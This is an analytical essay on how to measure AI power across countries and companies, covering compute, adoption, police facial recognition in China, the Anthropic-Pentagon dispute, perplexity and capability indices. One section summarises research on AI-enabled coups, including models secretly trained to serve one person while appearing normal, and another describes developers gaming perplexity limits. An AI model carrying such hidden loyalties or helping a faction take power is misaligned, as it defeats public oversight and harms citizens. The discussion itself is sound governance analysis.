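Usage rates rank countries differently from chip counts. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, which put the United States 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 percent. The Census Bureau found that about 10 percent of American firms used AI in autumn 2025, when it asked only about the production of goods and services, and about 18 percent soon afterwards, when it asked about any business function. These figures count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as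 an engineer who runs a hundred agents. Few people would call the Emirates the world's leading AI power, so a count of users is no better than a count of chips as a complete measure.

### Fast or slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better models, developing useful products, and adopting them. Companies can improve models quickly, but adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, users also need evidence that a system is safe.

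*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, points out that doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. It also argues that AI companies could automate their own research long before the rest of the economy catches up. Anthropic's revenue has since grown rapidly, which partly supports the reply. Such growth would be hard to explain if every industry were adopting AI slowly, but it could come mostly from a few industries.

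The disagreement matters because a lead in capability brings more power when institutions adopt AI quickly. If a hospital system needs five years to reorganise around AI, it loses little by starting with a model seven months behind the best. A developer that uses its newest model for research the day it finishes training gets the full benefit of a seven-month lead. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals while the AI Futures Project is right about AI companies.

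### Facial recognition and unrest

A police force can adopt AI much faster than a whole economy can, and the best evidence that police use of AI brings power comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether local governments bought facial recognition after unrest, and whether the technology then reduced unrest. The paper combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between AI firms and police or other public security agencies.

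When unrest in a prefecture (an area of local government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how widely figures vary. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, which suggests that officials were responding to the unrest. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked only at unrest that local weather helped to predict, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but has little to do with police buying plans. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, but it was sensitive to random choices in the statistical procedure. The median across 100 repetitions was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

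Police bought most of the technology where unrest was already common, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. To test whether the technology worked, Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest increased in each prefecture during weather that usually goes with it. The increase was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had one standard deviation more of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras combined.

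Cameras alone did not have this effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security did not have it either, which makes it less likely that the effect arose simply because places with more police AI were richer or better governed. Police departments that bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers and put more of the new ones in desk jobs, where they could act on what the software found. Horowitz considers this kind of reorganisation necessary.

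The size of this effect is also uncertain. With all of the study's controls, the estimated reduction is 28 percent, but the standard error is consistent with anything from about 2 to 54 percent. Police also chose how much AI to buy, so unmeasured differences between prefectures could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Still, the study measures a change in other people's behavior, which a count of chips can't do.

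The purchases also helped the firms that won the contracts. Two years after its first contract from an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products (49 percent) and was three times as likely to have begun exporting. A government that buys AI to control its citizens can also strengthen its AI industry.

All of this probably took very little compute. The study doesn't report how much, so what follows is a rough estimate. A good face recognition network of that period needed about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to process one face. If a prefecture had 10,000 cameras that each showed ten faces a second, recognising them all would take about eight H100s at 30 percent utilisation. Doing this in all 344 prefectures in the study would take about 2,800 H100s, or less than 0.2 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Finding the faces in the video would take more compute, but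 even ten times as much in total would be a small fraction of one company's chips.

Reading what people write takes more compute, though still not much by frontier standards. Suppose a government had a language model read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 1.4 billion people, and the model used 30 billion parameters for each token. At about two operations per parameter, this would take about 33,000 H100s, or roughly 3 percent of the compute that Epoch AI counted for Chinese companies. A government's share of world compute is therefore a poor measure of how closely it can watch its own citizens. Access to the cameras and messages, and a police force to act on them, matter far more.

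### Governments and the companies that hold compute

A government can also gain power from AI through its legal authority over companies that own or use chips. It has four main tools.

| Tool | What the government controls | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | What it buys, and on what terms | A company can refuse the terms and sell to others. |
| Licensing | Permission to build a data centre or offer a model to the public | Strict rules can hold back the country's own industry. |
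| Export rules | Which foreigners may buy or rent chips | Foreign buyers look for other suppliers. |
| Compulsion | Orders to provide a product or service | Courts can block an order, and skilled staff can leave. |

Chinese developers must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. American developers face fewer controls on their models, but they need permits to build data centres and connect them to the power grid. Chan describes energy as a growing bottleneck for American data centres, so whoever grants those permits has some influence over how fast a company can grow.

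A government can weaken its export controls by using them. Chan thinks that American controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but sped up China's efforts to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up about 41 percent of it. The United States still has leverage because Chinese chips are worse and scarcer, but buyers that switch to them are less exposed to future restrictions.

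In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested procurement and compulsion together. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but in autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

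On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

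The courts have so far split, partly because the government acted under two different laws. On August 27, the district court in California ruled that the broad ban was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but said the department could choose another supplier. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under the other law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

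Thayer (2026) defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, reasonably arguing that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company also had less control than Thayer's argument suggests, because its restrictions existed only in the contract. It could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude.

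By Dahl's definition, neither side had much power over the other in this matter, because the government didn't get Claude on its terms and Anthropic didn't keep its contract. But the government could use a legal order to impose a large cost on Anthropic, despite Anthropic's large share of compute and without owning a comparable stock of chips itself. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

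The compute may have helped indirectly by making Claude hard to replace. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. But Hegseth also said the department had many other suppliers, and a good alternative reduces a developer's bargaining power whatever the developer's share of compute.

A war could shift the balance further towards the government. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, partly because it didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict. If courts also allowed the government to compel developers, the government could direct far more compute in a crisis than it owns in peacetime, without changing any count of compute by owner, user or location.

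### A faction within a country

Legal authority is useful only if people obey it, and soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examine how AI could remove this obstacle in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which a small group could gain an advantage:

1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even when an order is illegal.
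2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to behave normally. Governments and armies then adopt it without knowing.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people control a model that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons, and use it before others can respond.

None of these requires a country to gain any chips. Suppose one company runs all of A's 80 chips, and its chief executive quietly reserves four of them for a private copy of its best unreleased model. A's share is still 80 percent, and the company still runs all of A's chips, but the executive may now have a better team of hackers and planners than the government. This is easier because the leading developers tend to hold back their best models.

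Secret loyalty wouldn't require the executive to set chips aside. If ministries and the army used the company's model for their ordinary work, every copy could serve the executive when it mattered. If B's government rented the same model, the loyalty would extend to systems in B. An analyst could know the owner, user, location and purpose of every chip and still not know whose instructions the models would follow.

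The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why the terms of use matter. If a government accepts a company's limits, unelected executives gain some say over its army. But removing those limits also removes a possible obstacle to a leader who wants to misuse the army, and terms that allow "all lawful uses" protect citizens only if somebody independent decides what is lawful. Davidson and colleagues propose guarding against both dangers by designing AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and by having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

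The paper argues from scenarios and past coups, since nobody has yet seized a country with AI. The routes to power it describes require AI that can replace many of the people a coup needs, and institutions that trust AI with weapons or important decisions. A secret loyalty built into an AI would also have to go undetected in testing, and people inside the company might notice and report it. Slow adoption would give a country some protection, because no one can take over its army through AI systems that don't control it.

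Competition offers some protection too. If other developers catch up within months, a faction has only that long to use its exclusive access. But a few months could be enough, because a faction that takes over a government gains its power to license, regulate and compel the developers that were about to catch up.

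## Which other measures would correct the picture?

A count of chips can't reveal a hidden loyalty in a model or an order that cuts off a supplier. Analysts have proposed other measures for most of the links between chips and control, though some of the most useful require figures that only AI developers have.

### Total compute and training runs

At the first link, an actor's total compute is a better measure than the size of its largest training run. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. At 30 percent utilisation, the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days. Comparing training runs would therefore leave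 out most of Anthropic's use of compute.

An analyst can refine the total by subtracting the chips an actor has committed to customers, which gives its net compute. The data for this are poor because outsiders see few contracts and have to guess how developers divide their chips between research and inference.

### Perplexity

Effective compute is harder to measure from outside because developers keep their efficiency multipliers secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and reflects both chips and methods.

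Perplexity is another way of writing the loss, L. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, L is the average of −ln p over many tokens, and

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's test code corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2.

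He proposed the measure mainly for safety. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up.

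Perplexity has one clear advantage over a chip count as a measure of power. If B improves its methods without buying chips, its perplexity falls but its compute share stays the same. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

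However, developers' loss figures aren't directly comparable, partly because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with −ln p values that add up to 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on this measure. OpenAI and Anthropic also each test their models on their own code.

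Both problems have solutions. An analyst can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and a third party could test every developer's models on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project think a dataset for this test would be fairly easy to make (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards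 more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The first drawback matters most for comparing actors. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they score 126 and 153.

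In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a measure based on loss would miss. He measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted an equation that predicts each reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so perplexity missed about half of the progress, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models, but the three Sonnets suggest that loss misses a lot of their progress too.

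Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch this trick by reading the training code and data, but might struggle with subtler ones, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

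How a developer would cheat depends on how others use its perplexity figure. A developer facing a limit wants its perplexity to look high so that it can keep improving its models, while one trying to impress investors or governments wants it to look low and might train on text that resembles the test. Perplexity is a reasonable measure of effective compute in pre-training if independent auditors run the test, but a poor measure of the finished model.

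### Capability scores and task length

Most single tests of finished models soon stop being useful because the best models reach the ceiling. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent by answering correctly.

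The ECI avoids this by combining many tests, so harder ones can replace those that models have mastered. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. As with Arena ratings, the starting values are arbitrary, so a lead in months is more informative than a lead in percent.

The lead in months is less precise than it looks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level American models had passed 4.4 months earlier. But the 90 percent interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models passed the bottom of that range 7.2 months before K3's release and the top 2.8 months before, so the highest estimate of the lag is more than twice the lowest.

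The index also can't show which leading developer is ahead. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, but each score is well inside the other's interval. The index doesn't show how much a gap in scores matters, either. Fogelson and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the distances between scores to mean anything.

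METR's task-length measure has more meaningful units. If A's model can finish tasks that take a person 16 hours and B's can only finish four-hour tasks, a manager knows what A can delegate and B can't. But the longer tasks in METR's collection also tend to need more specialised knowledge, so the measure mixes the ability to keep working with the ability to solve harder problems. Long tasks are also expensive to test, because researchers need to know how long a skilled person would take. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

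The ECI and METR's task length can give different estimates even of past progress. Epoch AI finds that progress on the ECI became 90 percent faster in April 2024, while METR's task length began growing 40 percent faster that October. Both support the claim that progress sped up, but an analyst who used only one could be badly wrong about how much. Whether a measure shows a gap between two developers closing also depends on whether it has a ceiling.

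### What developers keep inside

Public scores don't cover models that a developer hasn't released. An analyst could measure this hidden lead by subtracting a developer's best public score from its best internal one. Kaplan's reply showed scores for three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI published the loss of an unreleased November model but no capability score, so nobody can say which company's hidden lead is larger.

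A hidden lead could also grow if unreleased models speed up the research behind their successors. METR investigated this at Anthropic, without payment, by having staff work inside the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

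Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of it. If METR is right, Anthropic found a way to progress faster that counting its chips would not have revealed.

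The finding is weaker evidence that Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. This difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Nobody has published a comparable study of a second company, so rivals could have sped up just as much.

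Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company therefore has the most reason to withhold the evidence that would best reveal its lead.

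Even so, the public learned something from inside access that it could not have learned from Anthropic's own statement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but included a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

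Evaluators can find out much less with ordinary access. METR (2026) had only ten working days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit the published summary. Such an evaluation helps judge one model, but it can't show how quickly the company is improving the next one.

Companies have easier ways to measure the automation of research, but these can mislead. One is to ask employees how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and considered it weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and past research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

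Another measure is the amount of code a company writes. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work. If AI makes coding instant but the other work takes as long as before, research can only double in speed, however much more code they write. They may also start coding less promising ideas because trying them takes so little time. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that growth in code output overstates growth in research speed for reasons like these, though some of his colleagues dispute his model.

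### Use and influence

The most direct measure of AI work would be the number of tokens each developer's models produce. Some companies announce totals, but they count different things. In October 2025, Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. OpenAI said outside developers were sending 6 billion a minute through its programming interface, or about 260 trillion a month. OpenAI's figure left out ChatGPT, so the figures can't be used to tell which company's models did more work.

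Even complete token totals would overstate the work done by models that use many tokens for each task. Suppose A's model needs 1,000 tokens to finish a task and B's needs 14,000. If each completes a million tasks, B has produced 93 percent of the tokens but done only half the work. Counting completed tasks would be better, but nobody has a standard way to do that across millions of different uses.

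Revenue avoids this problem, since customers pay more for work they value more. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing only about fourfold, so its compute understates the change in its position that its revenue shows. But revenue can understate the value of the work. Todd points out that competition from open models holds prices down. A developer that gives its model away earns almost nothing from it, even if half the world's programmers rely on it.

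Surveys of users and firms also cover free models, but the Census Bureau's figures show how much the answers depend on a question's wording. Surveys are therefore most useful for tracking one country over time using the same wording.

None of these measures shows whether a developer could use its position to get its way. Public contracts, which many governments publish, come somewhat closer because they show which governments rely on which companies. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The four companies were equal by that measure, but the department excluded one of them within a year.

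That dispute suggests it would be better to ask what each side would lose if the other walked away. An analyst could record how long a customer would need to replace a supplier, how much worse the next best model is, and who has the legal or technical ability to cut off access. The department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude roughly indicates how long it expected the change to take. Clancy and Naugle's measure of sovereignty over compute covers part of this for countries. But no one collects the rest systematically, and a supplier's power to refuse may become clear only when the supplier refuses.

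The table matches the main measures to the links in the chain.

| Link | Measure | Main proponent or source | Data available | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Chips by user, with commitments subtracted | Epoch AI for the count by user | Estimates for the largest developers | Wide intervals; few public contracts |
| Effective compute | Perplexity on shared text | Pachocki | OpenAI's and Anthropic's own curves, on different code | Misses reinforcement learning; easy to manipulate |
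| Capability | ECI and lead in months | Epoch AI | Scores for public models since 2023 | Overlapping intervals; no unreleased models |
| Capability | Length of task | METR | Published test results | Longer tasks also need more specialised knowledge |
| Capability, hidden | Internal scores and pace of research | METR and Kaplan | Partial figures, mostly from Anthropic | The developer decides what to reveal |
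| Deployed AI work | Tokens, revenue and users | Developers, statistical agencies and Todd | Company announcements and surveys | Tokens per task, prices and questions all differ |
| Control over outcomes | Contracts, replacement time and power to refuse | Clancy and Naugle for compute | Contract records and court cases | Often unclear until a dispute |

### Combining measures into one score

Some institutions combine many such measures into a single ranking of countries. The 2024 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers 36 countries and groups 42 indicators under eight headings: research and development, responsible AI, the economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. Users can change the ranking by changing the weights. The tool measures how active a country's AI sector is, which is broader than power, so a country could rise in the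 ranking because its people like AI more.

In 2025, Harvard's Belfer Center published an index of critical technologies that covers 25 countries. It gives fixed weights to five technologies: 35 percent to semiconductors, 25 percent to AI, 20 percent to biotechnology, 15 percent to space and 5 percent to quantum technology. Chips can count twice, once under semiconductors and again under AI as computing power.

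Suppose A is better at AI, B is better at semiconductors, and they are equal in the other three technologies. The example first uses the Belfer Center's weights, then swaps the AI and semiconductor weights.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 60 |
| Semiconductors | 60 | 80 |
| Biotechnology, space and quantum | 50 each | 50 each |
| Total with AI at 25% and semiconductors at 35% | 61 | 63 |
| Total with AI at 35% and semiconductors at 25% | 63 | 61 |

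B leads under the first set of weights and A under the second. Someone studying the supply of weapons components might reasonably prefer the first set, and someone studying cyberattacks the second. But changing the weights can't reverse every ranking. The Belfer Center puts the United States ahead of China in all five technologies, so China would stay behind under any set of weights.

The way an index rescales its components can act as a hidden weight. Indices commonly give the best country 100 on each component and the worst 0. Suppose four countries have 80, 20, 10 and 1 chips. The second country gets 24 points and the third gets 11, even though the second has twice as many chips. If compute and public opinion have equal weights, the third country can make up the difference by scoring 13 points higher on public opinion.

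A weighted average also lets a high score on one component make up for a zero on another. Suppose one country scores 100 for chips and 0 for adoption, while another scores 45 for both. With equal weights, the first country ranks higher, by 50 to 45, even though it gets no AI work from its chips if nobody uses them. An index could instead use the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, which gives 0 and 45. This is a better fit when every component is essential, but the result depends heavily on the weakest component, which is often the worst measured.

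### A dashboard instead of a score

A dashboard shows the measures side by side without adding them up. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) does this for national resources. It describes each country's compute, economy and talent separately, and leaves all three out of the country's AI policy score. It also separates compute into public supercomputers, private clusters and commercial cloud services, because different people can use each. It doesn't merge estimates of talent into one ranking, because sources define AI jobs differently.

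A dashboard's main advantage is that readers can pick the row that fits their question. If A leads in compute and B in adoption, an analyst of productivity can give more attention to adoption without undoing somebody else's weights. A dashboard also makes gaps in the data obvious. A single score usually needs a number for every component, so whoever builds it may fill the gaps with guesses that readers never notice.

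A dashboard makes it easier than a single score does to choose a convenient answer. A minister can quote the row where the country is behind to ask for more chip funding, or the row where it is ahead to claim credit. Analysts can reduce this problem by saying which rows matter for a question before they look at the results. Researchers can also test a single score directly against outcomes, as Beckley did with disputes between states, but to test a dashboard they first need a rule for turning its rows into a prediction.

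Analysts can use the two together by publishing the separate measures and saying which weights would change the ranking. In the example above, A leads whenever AI has more weight than semiconductors. That condition is more useful than either total because readers can decide whether it holds for their question.

Every row should also refer to the same date. World computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. If two countries with equal compute both grow at that rate, and an analyst counts one in December and the other the following August, the second will appear to have more than twice as much.
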